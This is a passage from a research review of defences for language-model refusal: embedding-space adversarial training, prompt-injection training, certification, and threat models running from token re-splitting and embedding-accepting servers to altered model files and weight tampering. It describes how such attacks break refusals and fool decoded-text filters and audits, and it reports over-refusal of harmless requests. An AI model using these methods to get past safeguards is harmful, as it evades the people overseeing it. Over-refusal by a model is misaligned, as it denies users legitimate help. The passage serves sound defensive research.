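Regularisation preserved much more usefulness in Vicuna and somewhat more in Mistral, with slightly weaker protection. On Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 it improved protection with little further loss of usefulness. On Llama-3.1-8B it lowered the win rate by a further 16 points, and BEAST, another attack that appends tokens, succeeded about twice as often as it did after CAT (9.0% against 4.4%).

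The gains may not come from the penalty. The regularised runs gave the refusal loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT, and the lower weight alone could preserve usefulness. Changing β from 0.2 to 1.0 also made no consistent difference to robustness or usefulness.

### Adding displacements to rewritten requests

*MixAT* keeps the radius small but covers the neighbourhoods of many more texts. Half of its harmful examples are plain requests, and the other half are paraphrases written to persuade the model, with a displacement of up to 0.075 added to each token.

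The paper also retested earlier methods against a wider range of attacks. In each cell below, the first number is the share of 40 harmful requests that the model complied with in at least one of seven tests (the plain request and six text attacks). The second is the share of harmless requests it answered in XSTest, a set of 250 requests designed to reveal over-refusal. Latent adversarial training, in the fourth column, displaces hidden states instead of embeddings.

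| Model | Original | CAT | Latent adversarial training | *MixAT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100%, 99% | 68%, 50% | 98%, 93% | 15%, 74% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90%, 98% | 83%, 48% | 68%, 84% | 25%, 40% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100%, 99% | 93%, 52% | 75%, 79% | 15%, 40% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100%, 99% | 83%, 42% | not tested | 8%, 47% |

CAT looks much weaker here than in the original study because a request counts as broken if any attack succeeds. Against the CAT-trained Qwen2.5-14B, for example, GCG succeeded 5% of the time but PAIR succeeded 72.5% of the time.

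A comparison on Zephyr-7B separates the effect of the displacements from that of the paraphrases:

- Training on paraphrases without displacement left 77.5% of requests breakable.
- Training on displaced plain requests left 75%.
- Training on displaced paraphrases left 12.5%.

The third model also answered 93.6% of the harmless XSTest requests, almost the same as the 94% for paraphrases alone. These are single runs on 40 requests, but the differences are too large to be likely due to chance. A small displacement seems to help most when applied to text that already resembles an attack. However, the third model answered 7.5% of plain harmful requests, which is why *MixAT* mixes in plain requests.

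Repeating the search also helps. Computing all the attacks in advance on the original model instead raised the share of breakable requests from 15% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 55% on Llama-3-8B.

### Giving more weight to the hardest examples

CAT averages its loss over all harmful requests in a batch, so a few requests with a high loss can get lost among many easy ones. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, propose a method called WARDEN that gives the hard requests more weight. For a batch of B requests with losses L_i, it replaces the average with

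λε + (λ + κ) · log[ (1/B) Σ exp(L_i / (λ + κ)) ].

Here ε limits how far the weights on the requests may depart from equal weighting, rather than the length of a displacement. This departure is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference between probability distributions. Training adjusts λ, and κ is a small constant for numerical stability. Each request's weight in the update is proportional to exp(L_i / (λ + κ)), where L_i is its loss. If two requests have losses of 1 and 3, the one with the higher loss gets 88% of the weight when λ + κ is 1 and 55% when λ + κ is 10.

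WARDEN keeps the search and displacement limit of the method it builds on, so it doesn't widen the region that training covers. It can only make refusal more even across requests within that region. Added to CAPO on Mistral-7B, it reduced the average success rate over plain requests and three text attacks from 44% to 21%, with almost no change in usefulness. On Zephyr-7B, the rate fell from 23% to 12%, but the model answered only 47.5% of simple harmless requests, down from 97.5%.

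### Displacing hidden states instead

Training can also target what happens after the embeddings enter the network, as latent adversarial training does. Its results in the table above vary with who trained the model. Attacks could break the version of Llama-3-8B that the method's developers released on 40% of requests, compared with 67.5% for the version that the *MixAT* researchers trained with the public code.

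Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, replace the search with a fixed calculation. They subtract a model's average hidden state on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. The resulting direction, called the refusal feature, indicates how harmful a request appears in the model's hidden state. During training, they set the component of each harmful request's hidden state along this direction to its average for harmless requests, and teach the model to refuse anyway.

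Very different text attacks seem to have the same effect inside the network. Yu and colleagues compared four such attacks on three models and found that all of them shifted the hidden states away from the refusal feature. When they reset the feature to the value it normally has for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. If displaced embeddings also shift the hidden states away from this feature, a model could learn to resist them without any training on input vectors.

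However, the attacks did not match the refusal feature in the earliest layers, so the feature can't be used to find dangerous directions in the embedding space. Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the feature approximates the worst possible displacement of the hidden states, but they compared it with only 99 random vectors per request, which any directed displacement should easily beat.

Circuit breakers are a related defence that trains a model to disrupt the hidden states that would lead to a harmful answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced them in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) and reported low success rates even for attacks on the input embeddings. Schwinn and Geisler made a few simple changes to the embedding attack in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), and it then succeeded on 100% of requests, an increase of more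 than 80 percentage points. The original attack had therefore missed harmful points that existed. Neither attack had a distance limit, so we can't tell from these results whether circuit breakers protect the token regions.

### How reliable the measurements are

An attack's success rate can vary widely between runs. *MixAT* reports three runs of PAIR against the same CAT-trained Zephyr-7B, with success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%. The original study had reported 10%. GCG's success rate on this model stayed between 5% and 7.5%. Results varied most for models of intermediate robustness.

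Over-refusal also varies between training runs. Three Zephyr-7B models trained with *MixAT*, differing only in random seed, answered 88%, 74% and 63% of the harmless XSTest requests. A small difference in over-refusal between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better when each was trained only once.

Several common tests barely measure over-refusal. ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, compares the probabilities of the possible answers, so a model can score well on it and still refuse similar questions in conversation. *MixAT* reports that Qwen2.5-14B's score on the easier ARC questions rose from 83.8% to 86.2% after training, while the share of harmless XSTest requests it answered fell from 99% to 40%. Xhonneux and colleagues asked Zephyr-7B 5,700 MMLU questions in its normal chat format. The original model refused none, the CAT version refused 217 and the R2D2 version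 refused 308.

One cause is that most of the harmful training requests are commands beginning with phrases such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but complied when asked politely. It also refused a harmful request phrased as a command but answered the same request phrased politely. The model had apparently learned to refuse a grammatical pattern as well as harmful content.

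Too much training on refusal can also make models stop answering ordinary requests. Xhonneux and colleagues saw this happen, so they almost switch off each part of the refusal loss once it passes a threshold. Fu and Wang found these thresholds still too strict for some models. Vicuna's win rate fell from 77% before training to 24% with the original thresholds, and to 37% with looser ones.

### Training on stronger text attacks

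Developers can also improve robustness by searching for better attacks in text, which use only embeddings from the embedding table. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) does this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. It trains the model to ignore the hidden instructions and carry on with the user's task, so the results concern a different behaviour from refusal.

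For each training example, a language model proposes and improves injected texts, and the strongest of 240 attempts goes into the training set. The training loss is DPO with one change. Standard DPO keeps the trained model close to the original model's behaviour on the injected input, which is undesirable because the original model tends to obey the injection. SecPO instead uses the original model's probabilities on the same input without the injection:

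−log σ( β · [ log p(y⁺|x_inj)/p₀(y⁺|x_clean) − log p(y⁻|x_inj)/p₀(y⁻|x_clean) ] ).

CAPO's frozen copy also receives the request without the displacement, because Xhonneux and colleagues found that training became unstable otherwise. In both cases, the reference is the original model's behaviour on the unaltered input.

Training on the stronger attacks reduced the success rates of three adaptive attacks by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence. The new loss function reduced them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, an attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against the trained Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Scores on nine tests of ordinary ability did not drop noticeably.

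The experiment shows that text training can produce strong protection against attackers limited to text, with a much smaller loss of usefulness than in most of the results above, though on a different task and a newer model. Every input in this training consists of exact rows of the embedding table, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about points between the rows. The main threat model also excludes attackers who can read the model's parameters, who are the people able to supply displaced vectors.

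### What a proof could guarantee

Guaranteeing a radius requires a certificate, which is a proof that no displacement shorter than a stated length changes the outcome. The direct proofs for BERT-tiny, a very small model, covered only very small displacements.

Randomised smoothing scales better because it treats the model as a black box. Like RESTA, it adds noise to many copies of the input and takes a vote, but here the vote is on the whole decision to refuse or answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate and a share p of noisy copies leads to a refusal. Displacing the whole request by a total length r can reduce this share to no less than

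Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t. The majority therefore still refuses after any displacement shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p).

For embeddings of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, noise of length 2 per token has a σ of 1/32. If 99% of noisy copies refuse, the certified length is 0.073. If only one token moves, this is about 15% of a typical inner radius in Llama-3.1-8B, similar to *MixAT*'s training radius. If all 20 tokens in a request move equally, it is 0.016 per token, or 3.5% of the inner radius. Certifying the full inner radius for even one token at this noise level would require fewer than one noisy copy in 10^50 to fail to refuse, a rate too low to confirm by sampling.

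Larger noise would extend the certificate, but only if the model still refused most of the noisy copies. Under the noise that Dubey and colleagues used, Llama-3.1-8B did not refuse most copies on average. Training on noisy requests might raise the share it refuses.

Such a certificate would apply to the voting system, not to the model inside it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can enforce the vote, but someone who has downloaded the parameters can skip it. The certificate would also hold only for the requests tested, since a paraphrase has different embeddings and needs its own proof. It would not cover extra vectors appended to a request, because they add inputs instead of moving existing ones.

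## Which threat models the geometry matters for

A displaced vector can break a refusal only if someone can feed it to the model, and most users can't. How much the space around a token matters therefore depends on a person's access, including whether they choose the vector themselves, whether anything keeps it inside a token's region, whether anyone decodes it, and whether they have an easier way to get the same answer.

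### Text only

A user of a chat website can only type text, so every vector the model receives is an exact row of the embedding table, with no displacement. The operator already has the text and doesn't need to decode it from the vectors.

A user can still break refusals by changing the text of a request. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026), OLMo-2-7B gave no unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests as written, but gave unsafe answers to 19.5% of them after eight random character substitutions per request.

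If an attacker can only submit text, the space between the rows of the embedding matrix matters only indirectly. Training on displaced vectors can make some text attacks less successful, and testing with them may reveal weaknesses that text attacks could also exploit.

### Token IDs

Some programming interfaces accept token IDs instead of text. The user then chooses which embedding rows the model receives, but still can't supply a vector between rows.

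A user who sends token IDs has more freedom than one who sends text, because they can split the same text differently than the tokenizer would, for example by sending " apples" as " app" and "les".

Wolf and colleagues measured how splitting the same text into different tokens affects refusal. They gave OLMo-2-7B 200 harmful requests from AdvBench, changed only the token splits, and used a classifier to judge the answers.

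| Split | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0% |
| Random, with 21 to 40 extra tokens | 22.8% of attempts |
| Found by a search for splits that weaken refusal | 40.0% |

The displacement is zero in all three cases. A model could therefore refuse at every point in the token regions of the normal split and still fail when the same text is split differently. An attacker can also generate the random splits without knowing the model's parameters or output probabilities.

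Re-splitting seems to prevent the model from recognising that a request is harmful. Wolf and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt. It detected all 63 harmful test requests with normal splits, 60% with random splits of the same depth as the attack, and 32% with the searched splits. A second classifier, for the topic of the request, did no worse on searched splits than on random ones, so the search had damaged the refusal signal in particular. The later steps of refusal still worked, since adding a vector along the refusal direction to the hidden states made the model refuse 79% of the re-split requests it had previously answered.

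They then trained the model to respond to re-split prompts as the original model responds to normal ones. After the best version of this training, the search succeeded on only 2% of requests, and the model refused 6.8% of harmless XSTest requests, up from 6.5%. The training needed both harmful requests and heavily fragmented splits. With harmless prompts alone, the search still succeeded on 31.5% of requests, and with lighter splitting on 16.5%. Benchmark accuracy fell somewhat, Llama-3.2-3B refused more harmless requests after every version of the training, and some versions made OLMo more vulnerable to an attack that appends tokens.

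An operator can decode the IDs exactly, but a text filter won't detect anything unusual because the decoded text is the same. A better defense is to retokenize the decoded text and either compare the new IDs with the originals or give the model the new IDs. Neither option uses distances between embeddings.

### Images and audio

A model that accepts images usually has three parts. A vision encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, a small network called a projector or connector maps them into the language model's input space, and the language model processes them alongside the text embeddings. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak et al., 2026) shows that training only the projector is enough for a frozen language model to describe images. The user chooses the image, and the encoder and projector calculate the vectors from it.

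These vectors are usually far from any token embedding. *V-LynX* (2026) compared the vectors of video frames with token embeddings in four models. The table shows cosine similarities, converted from the paper's cosine distances. The last column estimates the length of a typical token embedding from the length of the average embedding and the average cosine between tokens, assuming that all token embeddings in a model have equal length.

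| Model | Cosine, frame with frame | Cosine, frame with token | Length of average frame vector | Estimated length of a token embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV-0.5B | 0.90 | 0.04 | 26 | 0.35 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 0.89 | 0.01 | 45 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.65 | −0.02 | 32 | 1.0 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | 0.89 | −0.01 | 42 | 1.0 |

The average length of a set of vectors is never less than the length of their average, so frame vectors are on average at least roughly 30 to 200 times as long as token embeddings. They are also nearly at right angles to the token embeddings and mostly point in similar directions to each other. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) sampled 10,000 image vectors from each of three models in the LLaVA family and also found cosines with token embeddings tightly concentrated around zero. In *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), even the best-matching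 token had a cosine of only about 0.1 with most image patches, little more than a random vector would get.

Each image vector has a nearest token, but at this distance being nearest means very little. If an image vector has length 40 and the tokens have length 1, a token with cosine similarity 0.1 to the image vector is 39.9 away, and a token with cosine similarity 0 is 40.0 away.

The nearest tokens can still carry some information. Krojer and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether any of the five tokens closest in direction to an image vector described its patch or something else in the picture. From the input layer onward, at least one did for 34% to 62% of vectors in models built on OLMo, but for fewer than 20% in those built on Qwen2. The average over 15 models and all layers was 32%, and it rose to 68% when the vectors were compared with hidden states from real sentences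 instead. At the input, image vectors most resembled hidden states from the middle layers, around the 8th to the 16th, so they seem to enter the network in a form that text reaches only after several layers. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) likewise found that image vectors form organised groups of their own before the first layer, with similar patches close together.

Image inputs therefore need their own safety training and tests, because we can infer almost nothing about them from how well refusal covers the token regions. A user who supplies an image has less freedom than someone who supplies vectors directly, because the encoder and projector limit which points an image can reach. But the measurements come from ordinary images and videos, and a deliberately crafted image might reach points outside the usual cluster. An operator who wants to filter such inputs would do better to inspect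 the image than to decode its vectors.

Audio can take the same route. *V-LynX* converts sound into a picture of its frequencies over time, passes it through the video encoder, and trains the encoder to produce vectors with statistics similar to those of video frames. The language model can then use these vectors, even though they are far from any token embedding. Other systems have separate audio encoders, whose vectors may lie elsewhere.

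### Servers that accept embeddings

Some servers let a remote user choose the vectors. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, accepts them through its text-completion and chat interfaces, and a single chat message can mix text and vectors. The operator has to turn the option on, and the documentation warns, "Only enable this flag for trusted users!" According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-62372* (2025), vLLM has also accepted precomputed image vectors since version 0.5.5. This removes the limits that an image encoder would otherwise impose.

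When a server accepts embeddings directly, nothing keeps a vector inside a token's region. NVIDIA, whose Dynamo software can pass embeddings to vLLM, says the server checks the data's format and size, then skips the tokenizer and the embedding table. The server does not decode the vectors, and even the prompt's length may be missing from the log. According to NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, the manual for a related product, the input token count might be 0 for such requests.

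NVIDIA presents the missing text as an advantage. A company can convert sensitive prompts into embeddings before sending them, so the server never receives the words. But if the embeddings are exact rows of the table, as in the manual's example, this gives little protection against the server's operator, who can look up each row in the same table. Stronger privacy requires altering the vectors, for instance by adding the kind of noise that text privacy researchers use. Honest users would then send altered vectors too, so the server couldn't simply reject all such vectors.

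The published security problems with this option concern crashes and memory errors, not refusal. OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes how malformed embeddings could crash a vLLM server or possibly let an attacker run code on it. The developers' first fix only turned the option off by default, so the problem remained for operators who turned it on (OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj*, 2026). Versions 0.24.0 and 0.26.0 fixed two further problems, a crash with certain models (OSV's *CVE-2026-55514*, 2026) and a gap in a later safeguard (OSV's *CVE-2026-73557*, 2026). vLLM's *Security* page also describes a limit on the memory supplied embeddings can use. A fully updated server is safer against malformed data, but it still passes any well-formed vector to the model.

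An attacker may have little reason to use such a server. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, points out that optimising a soft prompt requires access to both the model's parameters and its input embeddings. Someone who has the parameters can usually run the model on their own hardware. The server is more useful to them if the model is too large for that, or if it is connected to tools or private data. Adding random noise doesn't require gradients, but the sender still needs the embedding table to displace a particular text's embeddings. For a hosted open-weight model, that table is public.

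### Altered model files

In the cases so far, the person who sends the input is also trying to break the refusal. With an altered model file, the user may be the victim. An attacker changes a copy of an open-weight model before other people download it, and a company deploys that copy believing it behaves like the original.

The embedding table is part of the model download. If someone has shifted some of its vectors, ordinary text produces the shifted vectors without the user's knowledge. Whoever altered the file chose the shift in advance, and it is the same for every user.

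An auditor with the original table can detect any change by comparing it with the altered table number by number. Decoding each altered row to its nearest original token is a weaker test, because it misses changes that leave a row closest to its own original token. Decoding against the altered table would not reveal the change, because every row is at distance zero from itself.

A cryptographic checksum can reveal changes anywhere in a file. It is a short code calculated from every bit of the file, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the code, however far the alteration moves an embedding. A digital signature also ties the checksum to the publisher's secret key, so an attacker can't replace the file and the checksum together.

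These checks have limits:

- They show that a file is the one its publisher released, not that the publisher is honest or the model safe.
- People often republish models in smaller number formats. Such a copy has a different checksum from the original, so users have to trust whoever converted it.
- The tokenizer's files matter as well as the parameters. The retokenization results suggest that splitting text differently could weaken refusal without any change to the embedding table.
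- A check at download doesn't cover later changes. vLLM loads its cached files without cryptographic integrity checks, and its security page advises operators to keep the cache private. The same page lists functions that can replace a running model's weights or load adapters, some of which an API key does not protect.

Someone who can alter the model file doesn't have to change only the embedding table. They could fine-tune the whole model to stop refusing and publish that. A small change to a few rows might be harder to notice in ordinary use, but a checksum would detect it just as easily.

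### Full control of the weights

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can give it any vector as input, regardless of what the vector decodes to. They can also change the parameters, which is usually easier.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared five text attacks with six that alter a model's parameters, input embeddings or hidden states. Most of their experiments concern unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, in this case knowledge of biology that could be misused. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested 65 versions of the model on multiple-choice questions, where random guessing scores about 25%. The table shows results for the original model and three of the methods.

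| Method | Correct after unlearning | After best text attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

At most 16 steps of fine-tuning, on at most 128 examples, undid every method that left the model useful. A single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The tamper attack resistance method held up much better, but the resulting model had difficulty writing fluently.

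The results for refusal were similar to those for unlearning. Che and colleagues also tested nine published versions of the same Llama model, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, and found that tampering could break every kind of safety training in the set.

Wider coverage of the token regions therefore protects very little against an attacker with full control of the model. Even if a developer trained the model to refuse at every point of every region, the attacker could fine-tune it briefly, and it would then answer plain-text requests without a new search for each one. Better coverage might stop people who can run a model but not train it. That group is probably small, since optimising a soft prompt also takes gradients and some programming, and coverage would stop even fewer of them once someone else published a fine-tuned copy.

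Testing displaced vectors is easier to justify than defending against them. Evaluators want to know what a model can still produce, and text attacks may miss it. Che and colleagues found that tampering attacks, including those on embeddings, needed less computation than the leading text attacks. Across the 65 unlearned models, the success rates of embedding and text attacks were also correlated, so a low-compute test in embedding space gives some warning of weaknesses that users could exploit through text.

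It is unclear how reliable this warning is. The UK AI Security Institute ran private attacks on the same models, and correlations with those attacks were weaker. They held up best for two other forms of tampering: removing some of the parameters and fine-tuning on harmless text. All the models came from a single original model, and the nine refusal models were too few to establish a reliable correlation. Adding tampering results to text results moderately improved predictions of a model's worst failure under text attacks. In one comparison, the correlation between predicted and actual values rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

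Fine-tuning is also an alternative to soft prompts for testing a model. It did at least as well as the best of the five text attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as the institute's attacks on 60, so it gives a more conservative estimate of the worst case. But fine-tuning may teach a model something new. A soft prompt leaves the parameters unchanged, so it is better suited to finding out what the model could already do.

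Nordby turns this into a measurement. The more input vectors an optimiser needs to produce a behaviour, the further the model is from that behaviour. For a model M, a set of task examples D and a target loss T, the distance is

C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T,

where L is the model's loss with the best soft prompt of n vectors that the search can find. In the smallest model tested, with 70 million parameters, the loss on repeating a single token fell from 19.1 without a soft prompt to 1.81 with one vector and 0.0004 with four. Repeating a nine-token string was further away. Four vectors left a loss of 2.37, and it took 64 to bring it down to 0.005. On ordinary text prediction, which the model had already trained for, 64 vectors brought no improvement.

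In the experiment closest to testing refusal, Nordby tried to undo chat training by optimising soft prompts to make TinyLlama, a chat model, predict web text as it would have before that training. Sixteen vectors reduced the loss from 2.334 to 2.296, almost as much as 64 vectors did (to 2.294). However, a lower loss on web text doesn't show that the model would answer harmful requests.

Soft prompts can lead an evaluator to overestimate or underestimate what a model knows. A soft prompt of twenty vectors can contain tens of thousands of numbers, which may be enough to store an answer the model doesn't know. Che and colleagues reduced this risk by optimising each attack to work on many questions. A failed search for a soft prompt may only mean that the optimiser was poor.

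None of these evaluation uses requires the vectors to stay in token regions. Limiting their distance would only help show how close a failure lies to ordinary text. One could reasonably expect failures near token embeddings to be more informative about text attacks than failures far away, but no study appears to have compared the two.

### When someone reads the decoded text

Staying inside a token region matters mainly when a person or a filter checks the decoded text while the model runs on the original vectors. For example, the operator of an embedding server might convert each vector to its nearest token and send the resulting text to a filter. A displacement that crosses a border changes this text, perhaps into gibberish that the filter blocks, while one that stays inside the region leaves it unchanged.

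This is of limited help to a sender if the text is a harmful request, because the filter would still read that request and could block it. Harmless text is the larger concern. The experiments with GPT-2 and image models showed that a vector can decode to one thing and make the model do another. If similar vectors exist in chat models, a filter could approve an innocent sentence while the model received vectors that made it do something else. High refusal rates around harmful requests would not rule this out, because the displacement would start from a harmless request.

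Coverage around harmful requests matters more for audits. An auditor might find a harmful request in a log of decoded prompts, run it again as text and see the model refuse. If the original vectors were displaced from the token embeddings, the model may have answered the first time, and the auditor would be wrong to conclude from the refusal that the safety training had worked.

Operators can close both gaps without retraining the model. They can replace each vector with its nearest row, so that the model receives what the filter read, or reject any vector that isn't almost identical to a row. A tolerance of 1% of the embedding's length would exclude all the noise that Dubey and colleagues used, although a very short optimised displacement might still pass. Either rule also blocks legitimate soft prompts and privacy noise. An operator who needs to allow those can't rely on decoded text and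 has to judge the model's replies instead.

| Access | Who chooses the vector | Must it stay in a token region? | Does anyone decode it? | Easier route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Tokenizer and table, from the user's text | Always an exact row | No need, the operator has the text | None, text attacks are the only route |
| Token IDs | User, from the table's rows | Always an exact row | Easily done, but re-splitting leaves the text unchanged | Sometimes ordinary text attacks |
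| Images or audio | Encoder and projector, from the user's file | No, usually far from every token | Rarely, and the result is often meaningless | Often text attacks |
| Server that accepts embeddings | User | Only if the operator checks distances or reads decoded text | Not by default | Text attacks, or running a copy of the model |
| Altered model file | Whoever altered the file | No, and a checksum detects any change | Only an auditor with the original table | Fine-tuning the model before publishing it |
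| Full control of the weights | User | No | No | Fine-tuning |
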